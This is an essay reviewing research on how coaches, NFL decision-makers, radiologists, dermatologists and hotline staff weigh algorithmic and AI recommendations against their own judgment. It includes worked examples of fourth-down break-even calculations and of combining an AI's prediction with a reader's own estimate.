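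*Coach, Data Analyst, and Protector* (Brewer, Childs and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 17 staff from five sports teams at an elite US university. Only four were team coaches, and the rest included strength and conditioning coaches, dietitians, and athletic trainers, who treat and prevent injuries. Some worried about "black box" scores, which a supplier's software calculates from raw measurements by a method the staff can't inspect. If such a score falls from 80 to 62 overnight, a coach can't tell from the score alone whether the athlete is exhausted or the sensor slipped.

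The staff also sometimes avoided using tracking data they would otherwise have found useful, because they were concerned about athletes' privacy. Someone who measured only how often the staff used the data could easily mistake these privacy concerns for doubts about accuracy, and try to fix the problem with more accurate sensors.

Coaches have also objected to systems that give verdicts. *PoseCoach* (2022) describes software that compares a video of an amateur runner with videos of other runners and shows how their movements differ. The researchers interviewed a licensed running coach and a professional marathon runner for 50 minutes each. The coach said it was a significant advantage that the software doesn't classify a runner as right or wrong, because coaching is so personal. The interviews also produced a warning that severely overweight people could injure themselves by copying the way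 ordinary people run.

Athletes may resist impersonal advice too. *PXAI-Coach* (Bae, Laccetti and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that fully automated, generic systems had demotivated athletes. The researchers interviewed 27 college athletes and six of their coaches about wearable devices, and had them evaluate a prototype dashboard that included explanations of its output. They then produced design guidelines for such dashboards, such as letting users set personal goals. Interviews can't show whether coaches would make better decisions with one.

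*Global Insights on Wearable Technology Adoption by Coaches* (Düking, Forster and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, surveyed 130 coaches in 14 countries, all of whom used wearable technology to tailor training. About 88% used heart-rate data, and a similar share used GPS data. But the coaches rated the influence of wearables on their decisions as only moderate, with an average of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

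Coaches who rated the quality of a device's output more highly also reported that it influenced their decisions more. This would be consistent with calibrated trust if their ratings were correct, but the survey measured only the coaches' opinions of quality. A coach could be heavily influenced by a watch whose output looks precise but is wrong. The sample may also overstate how widely coaches use these devices, since coaches with no interest in wearables had little reason to fill in the questionnaire.

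Coaches may also pay attention to a number because it relates to their own goals. *You can't play in the Premier League without good sprint distance* (Nosek, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five academy coaches at one English football club about training-load data, which measure how much physical work players do. The remark in the title suggests why sprint distance would matter to someone preparing teenagers for a faster league. But a player who sprints further in training won't necessarily become a better footballer, and a recommender that aimed only at sprint distance could please this coach while making the team worse.

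### TacticAI and corner kicks

Football clubs also use data to plan tactics. Corner kicks, of which there are about ten in a match, suit this planning because play stops, the ball starts from a fixed position and the players can carry out a rehearsed routine. TacticAI, which Google DeepMind developed with Liverpool FC, proposes changes to where players stand and how they move at a corner. In *TacticAI*, Wang, Veličković and colleagues (2023) trained the system on 80% of a set of 7,176 Premier League corners and tested it on the rest.

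The system represents a corner as a network of 22 points, one for each player. Each point holds the player's position, velocity, height and weight at the moment of the kick, and a link between every two points records whether those players are opponents. The model updates its description of each player using those of the others, so a defender's description comes to reflect the striker nearby. It processes four versions of every corner, the original and three mirror images, because a corner from the left is much the same problem as one from the right. This helps the model learn from a limited number of matches.

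One part of TacticAI predicts who will touch the ball first. The right player was among its top three choices 78% of the time, compared with about 14% for three random guesses. Another part predicts whether there will be a shot, by considering each possible receiver in turn:

P(shot) = Σ P(shot | player i receives the ball) × P(player i receives the ball)

For example, suppose the ball has a 50% chance of reaching a striker who would shoot 40% of the time, a 30% chance of reaching a midfielder who would shoot 20% of the time, and a 20% chance of reaching a defender who would clear it. The chance of a shot is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.26. The two-stage method had an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.52 for predicting shots directly. The F1 score measures how well a model finds real shots without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

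A third part generates the alternative set-ups. It learned to reconstruct players' positions and movements from corners labelled with whether a shot followed. To get a recommendation, a coach changes the label. If a corner led to a shot and the coach sets the label to "no shot", the model generates defensive positions more typical of corners without a shot. It can produce several versions for the coach to compare by eye and by their predicted results.

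Positions that are common in safe corners don't necessarily make a corner safe. If the best defenders in the league happen to play for teams that favour a particular arrangement, the model may recommend that arrangement to everyone, even though the defenders' skill prevented the shots. The model has each player's height and weight but no direct measure of skill.

Wang and colleagues first checked the recommendations with TacticAI's own shot predictor. For 100 corners that had produced a threatening shot, the defensive changes lowered the average predicted chance of a shot from 75% to 69%. In a similar test, attacking changes raised it from 18% to 31%. But the generator and the predictor were trained on the same corners, so any error about what makes a corner dangerous could easily appear in both. Some of the change might also come from moving the players in any way, since almost any change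 to an unusually dangerous corner is likely to make it more ordinary.

In a case study, coaches and analysts from Liverpool FC could not distinguish TacticAI's suggestions from real tactics, and favoured them over existing tactics 90% of the time. This is strong evidence, much better than the approval of lay participants would be. It shows that the recommendations look sensible to professionals, who might therefore be willing to try them.

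The experts' judgments don't show that the recommendations would produce more goals or prevent any. The experts were judging set-ups that no team had played, and if they could already tell by looking which set-ups work best, the club would have little need for TacticAI. They also came from the club that helped develop it, and may share ideas about corners that another club's staff would dispute. TacticAI also repositions one team's players while leaving the other team's where they were, but in a match, an attacker who sees a defender leave the near post will probably run there.

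Testing whether TacticAI helps teams score more goals from corners would take a lot of data. Suppose a team scores from 3% of its corners and TacticAI raises this to 4%. With five corners a match over a 38-match season, the team would go from about six goals to about eight, and luck alone often makes a bigger difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 10,600 corners, half with the tool and half without it, which is more than TacticAI's entire dataset. Counting shots would give an answer sooner because they are more common than goals, but a team can also take more shots by taking worse ones.

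### Language models as coaches

TacticAI needed tracking data from a professional league, but anyone can now ask a chatbot for a training plan. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026) describes AI coaches that use language models to write such plans, including some specialised for boxing and table tennis. It also covers systems that help treat injuries, plan rehabilitation and motivate people to exercise. Many of these systems advise the athlete directly, so there may be no coach to notice a bad recommendation.

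A few coaches have used chatbots to plan their own training. The Star's *To reach their fitness goals, they hired ‘CoachGPT’* (2026) reports on Jon Mott, a running coach in Florida who let ChatGPT plan his half-marathon training to see what he was competing with. It also quotes Chris Doenlen, a former strength coach who now works at Anthropic and uses the company's model, Claude, to train for long-distance cycling. Doenlen found the plan reasonable and similar to what a person might produce after careful research. Although he has reason to favor the product, he also said that good trainers rely on context and nonverbal cues, whereas the AI "exists in a pure vacuum" apart from what the user types in. Health coaches made much the same complaint about data from watches.

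*Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (Lee, 2025) followed one runner who prepared for a half-marathon with a general-purpose language model for about two months. The runner uploaded training logs and occasional screenshots from fitness apps, and the model planned sessions, explained them and offered encouragement. Lee tracked the runner's performance, but most people who train for two months get fitter, and without a comparison the study can't show how much the model contributed. The study also involved no human coach, so it can't show whether the model would improve a coach's decisions.

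None of these studies compared the results of athletes whose coaches did and did not use a recommender. The running-coach experiment measured the accuracy of the predictions and the coaches' trust in them, and the experts at Liverpool gave their preferences. Giving one group of athletes an AI-written programme and another group an ordinary one wouldn't be enough, because it would test the programme and not how a coach uses it. Researchers would also have to record what each coach planned before seeing the recommendation.

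Marathon running would be a practical place to try this. Researchers could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of the coaches and compare each runner's finish time with a prediction made before the coach saw any advice. If the differences between finish times and predictions have a standard deviation of eight minutes, the researchers would need about 250 runners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of two minutes. With ten runners per coach, the study would need 50 coaches in all, or somewhat more because runners who share a coach tend to have similar results.

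## Fourth-down advice in American football

American football already has a large public record of professional coaches' decisions, whereas testing a tool on marathon runners would take hundreds of athletes. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) draws on 94,786 fourth-down decisions from National Football League (NFL) games since 1999.

A team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance it ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more; otherwise the other team takes over where the ball is. On fourth down the coach has three options. The team can "go for it", using the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards. It can punt, kicking the ball far downfield so that the opponents take over farther from scoring. Or, if it is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points. A touchdown is worth about seven, so a team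 that kicks a field goal when it is near the goal gives up a chance at more points. "Fourth-and-3" means fourth down with three yards to gain.

Statistical models estimate the team's chance of winning under each option, so a coach can compare the options on one scale. But the public record doesn't show what advice the coach saw. The NFL's statistics service, Next Gen Stats, built its Decision Guide for fans, according to *Introducing the Next Gen Stats Decision Guide*. Nearly every team had its own analyst, whose advice came on paper, often on a single card, because league rules at the time barred technology from the coaches' booth. Published figures on how often coaches "follow" a model therefore show only how often their decisions matched it.

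### The break-even chance

Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning if it goes for it and succeeds, 42% if it fails, and 50% if it punts. If p is the chance of success, going for it is better when

0.60p + 0.42(1 − p) > 0.50.

This simplifies to 0.18p > 0.08, so p must be above 44%. In general, the break-even chance is (value of kicking − value of failing) / (value of succeeding − value of failing).

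If the model estimates a 47% chance of success, going for it gives the team a 50.5% chance of winning, and the model recommends it. If the true chance of success is 42%, the team's chance of winning falls to 49.6% and the coach should punt. An error of five percentage points, which is easy to make about one play against a particular defence, therefore reverses the advice. The calculation is even more sensitive to the value of the punt. If punting actually gives a 51% chance of winning, the break-even chance of success rises from 44% to 50%.

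Some recommendations would hold even if the estimates had much larger errors. In a 2020 game, the Indianapolis Colts were tied with Houston with just over three minutes left, and needed about a quarter of a yard for a first down. Next Gen Stats estimated that they had an 81% chance of gaining it and a 42% chance of making a 54-yard field goal. It put their chance of winning at 69% if they went for it and 56% if they kicked. They went for it, and soon scored the winning touchdown.

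Sports Info Solutions' *What Liam Coen Means When He Says It's 100% A Go* discusses a decision by the Jacksonville Jaguars' coach in which the model's recommendation would have changed only if the chance of success had been as low as 15%. This threshold is useful to a coach because someone who knows that the team is playing badly can't easily adjust a win probability, but can judge whether the chance of success is really that low.

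### How often coaches' decisions match the advice

Next Gen Stats calls a recommendation strong if it improves the chance of winning by at least two percentage points. When its model strongly favoured going for it, teams did so 31% of the time in 2017, 43% in 2018 and 53% in 2020, according to *NFL's best fourth-down decision-makers*. *Next Gen Stats Decision Guide* (2021) reports that teams went for it on 147 of 268 such decisions (55%) in the first nine weeks of 2021. When the model favoured a punt by the same margin, teams punted at least 98% of the time. Almost all the disagreement with these two kinds of advice therefore came from coaches who kicked when the model favoured going for it.

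By 2025 much of this gap seems to have closed. *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs*, an article by the Los Angeles Rams, reports that the team went for it on 18 of the 21 occasions when Next Gen Stats recommended it, or 86%. That was only the fourth-highest rate in the league, and the Chicago Bears were tenth with 83%. Between 2016 and 2020, no coach had exceeded 80% in a season. The article doesn't state how large an advantage counted as a recommendation, so the comparison is rough. A different model, by the analyst Ben Baldwin, put the Rams' 2025 figure at just under 60%, counting only advantages of one point or more and leaving out games the team had little chance of winning.

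The 2026 season is still under way, and the available rankings measure how aggressive coaches are, not how often they agree with a model. In late October, Smith (2026), in *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more*, reported that the Bears' coach was being more aggressive than Detroit's Dan Campbell, who had just gone for it at his own 24-yard line late in a game. Two weeks later, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* ranked Campbell and New England's coach highest.

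Fourth-down attempts have risen sharply too. Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) counts 451 in 2014 and 766 in 2024. The team totals in *2025 Offensive and Defensive Fourth Down Conversion Rates* add up to 886, or nearly 28 per team, compared with 14 in 2014. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives a higher 2025 figure of 30.75 per team, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The rise wasn't steady. TheScore's *Inside the NFL's 4th-down numbers and this season's interesting trend* found that attempts fell from 1.46 per team per game in 2021 to 1.32 early the next season.

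The models aren't the only reason teams go for it more often. Newsday reported in December 2025 that new kickoff rules had moved teams' average starting position forward by more than five yards in two years. Teams that start closer to the opponents' goal face more fourth downs in places where going for it makes sense.

### Caution, risk and reputation

The economist David Romer argued in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006) that coaches were too cautious on fourth down. He compared kicking with going for it by the average points each would produce, and used third-down plays to estimate the results of going for it. Later models use the chance of winning, which is what teams want to maximize, and most also support his conclusion. Yam and Lopez (2019) estimated that teams would win about 0.4 more games per year on average if coaches were less cautious.

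Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, assumed that coaches were choosing well by their own standards and worked out what attitude to risk would explain their choices. Suppose that going for it gains a team two points if it works and loses two if it fails, with a 55% chance of success, while a punt always loses half a point. Going for it gains 0.2 points on average, so it is better than punting by that measure. But a coach might judge each option by its 30th percentile, a fairly poor result. Failure makes up the worst 45% of outcomes, so by this standard going for it counts as a two-point loss and the punt is better.

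The researchers found that low percentiles generally best reproduced coaches' decisions from 2014 to 2022. Coaches accepted more risk in the opponents' half than in their own, and more in later seasons. When a team in the opponents' half had less than a 5% chance of winning, its coach took about as much risk as Baldwin's model recommended.

A coach who cares only about winning has no reason to avoid variable results, because a narrow defeat counts the same as a heavy one. So if coaches are averse to risk, they must be protecting something else, and their reputation is an obvious candidate. Fans may blame a coach for a failed gamble but accept a routine punt, though a gamble poses little risk to the coach's reputation when everyone already expects defeat. Sandholtz and colleagues mention social conformity as a possible motive but didn't measure it.

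Their method also can't separate a coach's aversion to risk from a low opinion of the team. In the example, a coach who thought the chance of success was 35% would punt even with no aversion to risk. Baldwin's model also came out as more tolerant of risk in the opponents' half, although it uses the same objective everywhere on the field. The researchers suspect that this difference comes partly from bias in the data, which could also distort their estimates for coaches.

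Concern for reputation could now make coaches bolder rather than more cautious. Sean McVay, the Rams' coach, said he had become bolder because "you don't want to be behind the curve". When most of the league goes for it on fourth-and-1, a coach has to do more to justify a punt. Growing agreement with the models might therefore reflect fashion as much as trust in them.

Coaches may also overreact to single results. Sandholtz and colleagues cite research by Roach and Owens finding that earlier fourth-down failures in a game affect coaches' later decisions more than successes do, and make those decisions worse. In a play-off game against Carolina, McVay's Rams failed on a fourth-and-3 just before half-time, but he still went for it again when they were behind in the fourth quarter. They succeeded and won by three points.

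### Uncertainty in the recommendation

Perhaps some of the coaches who kicked were right and the model was wrong. Brill and colleagues examined a 2023 game in which New England trailed by four points in the third quarter and faced fourth-and-3, 17 yards from the end zone. Their own model gave these estimates:

| | Chance of success | Chance of winning if it succeeds | Chance of winning if it fails | Overall chance of winning |
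|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |

Going for it is better by 1.1 points, and it breaks even at about a 41% chance of converting. Baldwin's model had rated the same decision a "strong" go, with a 3.6-point advantage. A typical coach would have kicked 85% of the time, according to a separate model of coaches' habits.

To find out how much the estimate depended on chance, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew games at random from the real record, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and resampled the sequences of plays within each game. They fitted the whole model to each of 101 such datasets. In the New England case, 44% of the refitted models recommended the field goal, and the 90% interval for the benefit of going for it ran from −4 to +5 points.

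The estimates are uncertain even though the main dataset has 229,635 first-down plays. Those plays come from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result. The researchers had found in a simulation that this makes the data about half as informative as the number of plays suggests. The model must also estimate how the score, the time left, the position on the field and several other factors jointly affect the result.

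A large estimated advantage doesn't guarantee a reliable recommendation. In one Chicago game the model favoured a field goal by 4.2 points, yet 40% of the refitted models recommended going for it. In a Baltimore game it favoured a punt by only 1.3 points, but most of the refitted models also recommended punting. Brill and colleagues call a recommendation confident when at least 83% of the refitted models produce it. Only 48% of fourth-down decisions from 2018 to 2022 had a confident recommendation.

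Uncertainty from limited data is a good reason not to criticise a coach over a close call, but it doesn't make kicking the better choice. The coach still has to choose, and the option with a small estimated advantage is the best guess available. Random errors should also favour kicking about as often as going for it. Among the confident recommendations, coaches chose correctly on 91% of plays where they should have kicked but only 49% of plays where they should have gone for it. Limited data can't easily explain such a large difference.

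Bias in the models might explain part of the gap between their advice and coaches' decisions. Bootstrapping doesn't detect mistakes that every refitted model shares, and Sandholtz and colleagues cite two that make models recommend going for it too often. Good teams go for it more often, so past results exaggerate an ordinary team's chances. Public data also round the distance to whole yards, while the coach can see whether "one yard" is really a few inches. Teams that went for it on fourth-and-1 had 20% less distance to gain than teams that didn't, so some apparent overrides of the advice were sensible responses to a longer distance.

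Over-caution remains the best explanation for most of the gap in those years, though its size is uncertain. Teams succeeded on 46% of attempts in 2014 and 57% in 2024. If coaches had already been taking all the good opportunities, the extra attempts should have lowered the success rate. But better quarterbacks and more short-yardage attempts may also have raised the rate.

### Whether the advice wins games

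Yam told Inside Science that teams that went for it had gained 2.6% more win probability than teams that didn't. That supports the advice, but the gain is in a model's estimate of the chance of winning, not in games won. Yam also warned that defences might adapt if teams went for it more often.

Comparing teams' records is a misleading way to judge whether fourth-down attempts help, because many attempts come from teams that are already losing late in games and have to take chances. In 2025 the five teams with the most attempts won 25 of their 85 games, while the five with the fewest won 57. The New York Jets tried 41 times and finished 3–14, while the Seattle Seahawks tried 12 times and finished 14–3.

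Sandholtz and colleagues accounted for team strength and found that coaches with a higher tolerance for risk gained more points on fourth down. But risk tolerance explained only about 5% of the variation, and gaining more points on fourth down doesn't necessarily mean winning more games.

A randomized test of fourth-down advice would take a long time. Suppose researchers randomly chose half the teams each season to follow the advice, and that doing so added 0.4 wins per team. Luck alone gives a team's 17-game record a standard deviation of about two wins. Even with perfect adjustment for team strength, the researchers would need about 26 seasons for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, so advice can be worth taking even if its effect is never visible in the standings.

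### What agreement leaves out

Because results are so noisy, agreement with a model can seem a better way to judge coaches. In the first half of the 2021 season, Cleveland's Kevin Stefanski went for it on 12 of the 13 fourth downs where a model strongly recommended it, the highest rate in the league. His team succeeded on only seven of its 18 fourth-down attempts. A team with a 55% chance on each attempt would convert seven or fewer about one time in eight, so the failures are weak evidence against his decisions.

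The 12 out of 13 figure is also weak evidence in their favour. It covers only situations where the model recommended going for it, so a coach who never kicked would score 100%. It also counts justified overrides against the coach, such as a punt after the quarterback has hurt his hand.

PFF measures how often teams' decisions match its model across all fourth downs, so teams don't score well just for being bold. From 2021 to 2025, Seattle made the fewest fourth-down attempts in the league and matched the model 79.8% of the time, while Cleveland made the second most and matched it 79.4% of the time. But many fourth-down decisions are easy, and fewer than ten percentage points separated the highest-scoring team from the lowest.

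Brill and colleagues prefer to judge coaches only on the confident recommendations. John Harbaugh, whose Baltimore team had invested heavily in analytics, is near the top of their ranking, but so are Ron Rivera and Pat Shurmur, who had a reputation for traditional decisions. Rivera and Shurmur may have recognised the obvious cases for themselves, but the public record can't confirm this because it doesn't include coaches' first judgements.

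## When experts set the recommendation aside

Suppose a tool gives three running coaches a predicted time of 3:20 for a runner, and each plans for 3:30 instead. The first rarely gives much weight to anyone else's opinion. The second stopped believing the tool after it missed by 15 minutes last month. The third knows that the runner has just had a fever. A log of their decisions would show three identical overrides, although only the third coach has information about the runner that the tool lacks. A club that wanted fewer bad overrides would need to know the reason for each one, because a reminder of the tool's accuracy might help the second coach but shouldn't change the third coach's mind.

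### Discounting other people's advice

People discount advice from humans as well as from machines, so giving little weight to a tool's advice doesn't by itself show distrust of tools. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) isolated the effect of the source by giving people identical advice and changing only its label. In one experiment, 202 lay participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The true weight was 164. Participants moved 45% of the way to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people. Algorithms also had more influence when participants predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When 119 academics, many of them specialists in judgment, forecast the result of the attraction experiment, they expected advice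 from people to have more influence.

Lay people still gave the algorithm too little weight. In another experiment, the algorithm's estimate was the average of 314 people's guesses, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright. They moved only 34% of the way toward it.

Much of this resistance seems to come from people's confidence in their own judgment. Logg and colleagues asked 403 participants to choose whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's would determine their bonus. When the person was another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own estimate. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but those who could choose their own estimate were more confident in it than the others were in another participant's.

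The researchers then compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events: strong sales at Tesla, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. Lay people again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm. The professionals discounted advice heavily whether it was labeled as coming from people or from an algorithm, moving their estimates toward it by less than the 30% or so typical in such studies. The two groups were about equally accurate with advice from people, but lay people were more accurate with advice from an algorithm because they relied on it more.

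The evidence that the professionals discounted the advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate. The accuracy scores cover only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, so anyone who chose a higher number did better. Three different events could have produced a different result. But private knowledge is unlikely to explain the discounting as a whole, because the professionals also discounted advice about a stranger's weight, which a career in national security does little to help them guess.

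### Losing faith after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond after seeing a model make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 lay participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some first worked through 15 practice cases and saw how their own forecasts, the model's or both compared with the actual results, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

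Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger than the model's. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so self-regard can't be the whole explanation.

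Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the model missed by about 23 percentile points on average and some participants may have expected near-perfect forecasts. Their trust may even have become better calibrated. Their mistake was to abandon the model for a forecaster who missed by 27 points. It is useful for a coach to know that a tool was 15 minutes out, but the coach also needs to know how far out their own predictions would have been for the same runners.

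This result is compatible with Logg and colleagues' finding that people like algorithmic advice, because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm err. Before seeing any results, participants in the 2015 studies also chose the model about as often as the human, or more often.

Losing trust in a system can also be the right response. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates. In one part of the game, an AI could answer without consulting its team, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and did so mainly in response to its recent accuracy. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on, though they usually muted them later than they would have with perfect foresight.

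The quiz players had more to learn from errors than Dietvorst's participants did. The 16 AI systems ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy, and the players didn't know at the start how accurate each one was, so a few early mistakes were good evidence that a system was inaccurate. A coach who has used one tool for 500 races should barely change their opinion of it after one more error.

### Forecasts that people may adjust

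Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, then looked for a way to get people to accept an imperfect model. They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 points on average. Only 32% chose to use the model's forecasts when they had to take them unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points.

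The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 online participants, 47% accepted a fixed model, while 71% accepted one whose forecasts they could adjust by up to ten points, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. Those allowed two points moved the forecasts by 1.3 on average. The groups who could adjust the model made smaller errors, because more of them used it. People who had used an adjustable model were also more satisfied, and more willing to keep using it after seeing how it had performed.

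Limiting how much people could change each forecast worked better than limiting how many forecasts they could change. Another version let people change 10 of 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. It was equally popular, but in one study its users did no better than the group offered the fixed model, because they made large changes. With a two-point limit, a person's changes can't add more than two points to the model's average error.

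But the participants had the same information as the model, so they had no good reason to change its forecasts much. The running coaches who adjusted a prediction tool, by contrast, knew their runners. A coach who knows that a runner has a fever might need to add 20 minutes to the predicted time, and a two-minute limit would prevent that useful correction. A small limit is a sensible remedy for a dislike of fixed forecasts, but experts who can state what the model has missed should be allowed to exceed it.

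### How radiologists combined their reading with an AI's

Radiologists often have information that an AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how much this information helped and how well radiologists combined it with an AI's prediction. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and all three together. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and was not given the history.

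For each possible diagnosis, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read each case only once. Others read the same cases under all four experimental conditions, at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget the earlier readings. Another group read each case without the AI and then again with it. The researchers scored everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

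Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray and thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a high probability. Results that high are six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. If the AI's result were independent of her reading, she should multiply her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%.

The two readings aren't independent, because both come from the same X-ray. A shadow that made her suspicious probably affected the AI too. Suppose that among patients whose X-rays look the same to her, such a high AI result is only twice as common in those with pneumonia. Then the right odds are 2 to 4, or 33%. Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from this ideal with a formula:

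log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result) + d × log(odds from own reading).

The likelihood ratio is the "six times" or "twice" in the example. An ideal radiologist uses the ratio of two and gives both sources full weight, so b and d are both 1. The researchers call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and signal dependence neglect when the radiologist uses the ratio of six, as if the AI had looked at something else.

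| How the radiologist uses the AI | AI adds some information (true ratio 2) | AI adds nothing new (true ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% | 20% |
| Combines it correctly | 33% | 20% |
| Gives it half weight (b = 0.5) | 26% | 20% |
| Gives it half weight and treats it as independent | 38% | 38% |

Automation neglect alone leaves her between her first opinion and the right answer, so she still gains from seeing the AI's estimate. Treating the AI as independent can make her worse off. In the last column, the AI's estimate reflects only what she already saw in the X-ray, but she counts it as a second opinion and nearly doubles her own estimate. A coach makes the same mistake if he expects a 3:20 marathon because of a runner's fast half-marathon, then becomes more confident when a tool that uses the same half-marathon also predicts 3:20.

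The radiologists made both errors. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. When they saw its predictions, they moved their own probabilities towards the AI's, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. Their readings improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but made those who were confident less accurate.

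Radiologists took about as long to read a case with the AI as without it, so a hospital that gave the tool to all of them would not have improved accuracy or saved time. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the hospital would do better to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI.

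Low trust is a poor explanation for the radiologists' mistakes. Before they started, they saw evidence of the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% later said they thought the AI was inaccurate. The researchers don't claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

The clinical history, unlike the AI, improved accuracy. The five specialists who set the standard had also read the history, which may have helped other radiologists who read it to agree with them. Still, the history could clearly justify an override. An opacity on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. Since the AI isn't given this information, a radiologist who overrides it because of the cough may well be right.

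### Dermatologists and quiz players

Experts in other fields have made far less use of good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports an experiment on 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", and after seeing an AI's rating of each image, they could revise their own. The experimenters set the AI to be right on 19 of the images and told the dermatologists it was about 80% accurate.

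The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65% after they saw the AI's recommendations, but it would have reached 79% if they had always followed them. They switched to the right answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. They kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 86%. They learned how the AI had done on each image only after finishing, so seeing its errors can't have put them off. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI slightly less.

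These figures show the dermatologists giving way to wrong advice (14%) more often than to right advice (10%), but the scoring exaggerates their failure because it counted any answer from 41 to 60 on the 100-point scale as wrong. Suppose a dermatologist rates a lesion at 30, the AI classifies it as malignant, and the dermatologist moves to 45. The scoring treats this as abandoning a right answer if the lesion is benign, and as ignoring good advice if it is malignant. Measured by weight of advice, which takes account of partial movement, the dermatologists followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice. Even so, a gain of one percentage point is small when the AI was much more accurate than they were.

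The quiz players did much better. In another part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Gor and colleagues found that when a team's first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, the team kept its own answer in 3.9% of cases (about 39 of 998). Teams whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where at least one AI was wrong (about 11 of 666).

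Confidence explains most of the missed chances. Teams that were sure of a wrong answer kept it 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Agreement from an AI made this worse, mainly among the confident teams. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases.

The quiz players were probably better at taking advice because they could often tell when they needed it. About half the time, they had no answer or little confidence in their answer. Expert players can also recognise a correct answer when they see it, because it fits the clues. A dermatologist who sees "83% malignant" has no such way to check it, and can feel as sure of a wrong diagnosis as of a right one.

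### Do overrides in the field use private knowledge?

In experiments that use past cases, experts lack most of the private information they might have in their own work. Experts in field studies still have that information, but researchers then have to work out what would have happened if the experts had followed the recommendation.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect use the tool's risk score, from 1 to 20, to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical error fed the tool some wrong data, so staff saw some incorrect scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required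 a supervisor's approval.

The hotline staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else, such as the caller's account or the family's records. This is good evidence that they could tell some bad scores from good ones. But the study compared the scores with those from the corrected version of the same tool, not with what happened to the children, so it doesn't show whether staff were right to override scores that the tool had calculated properly.

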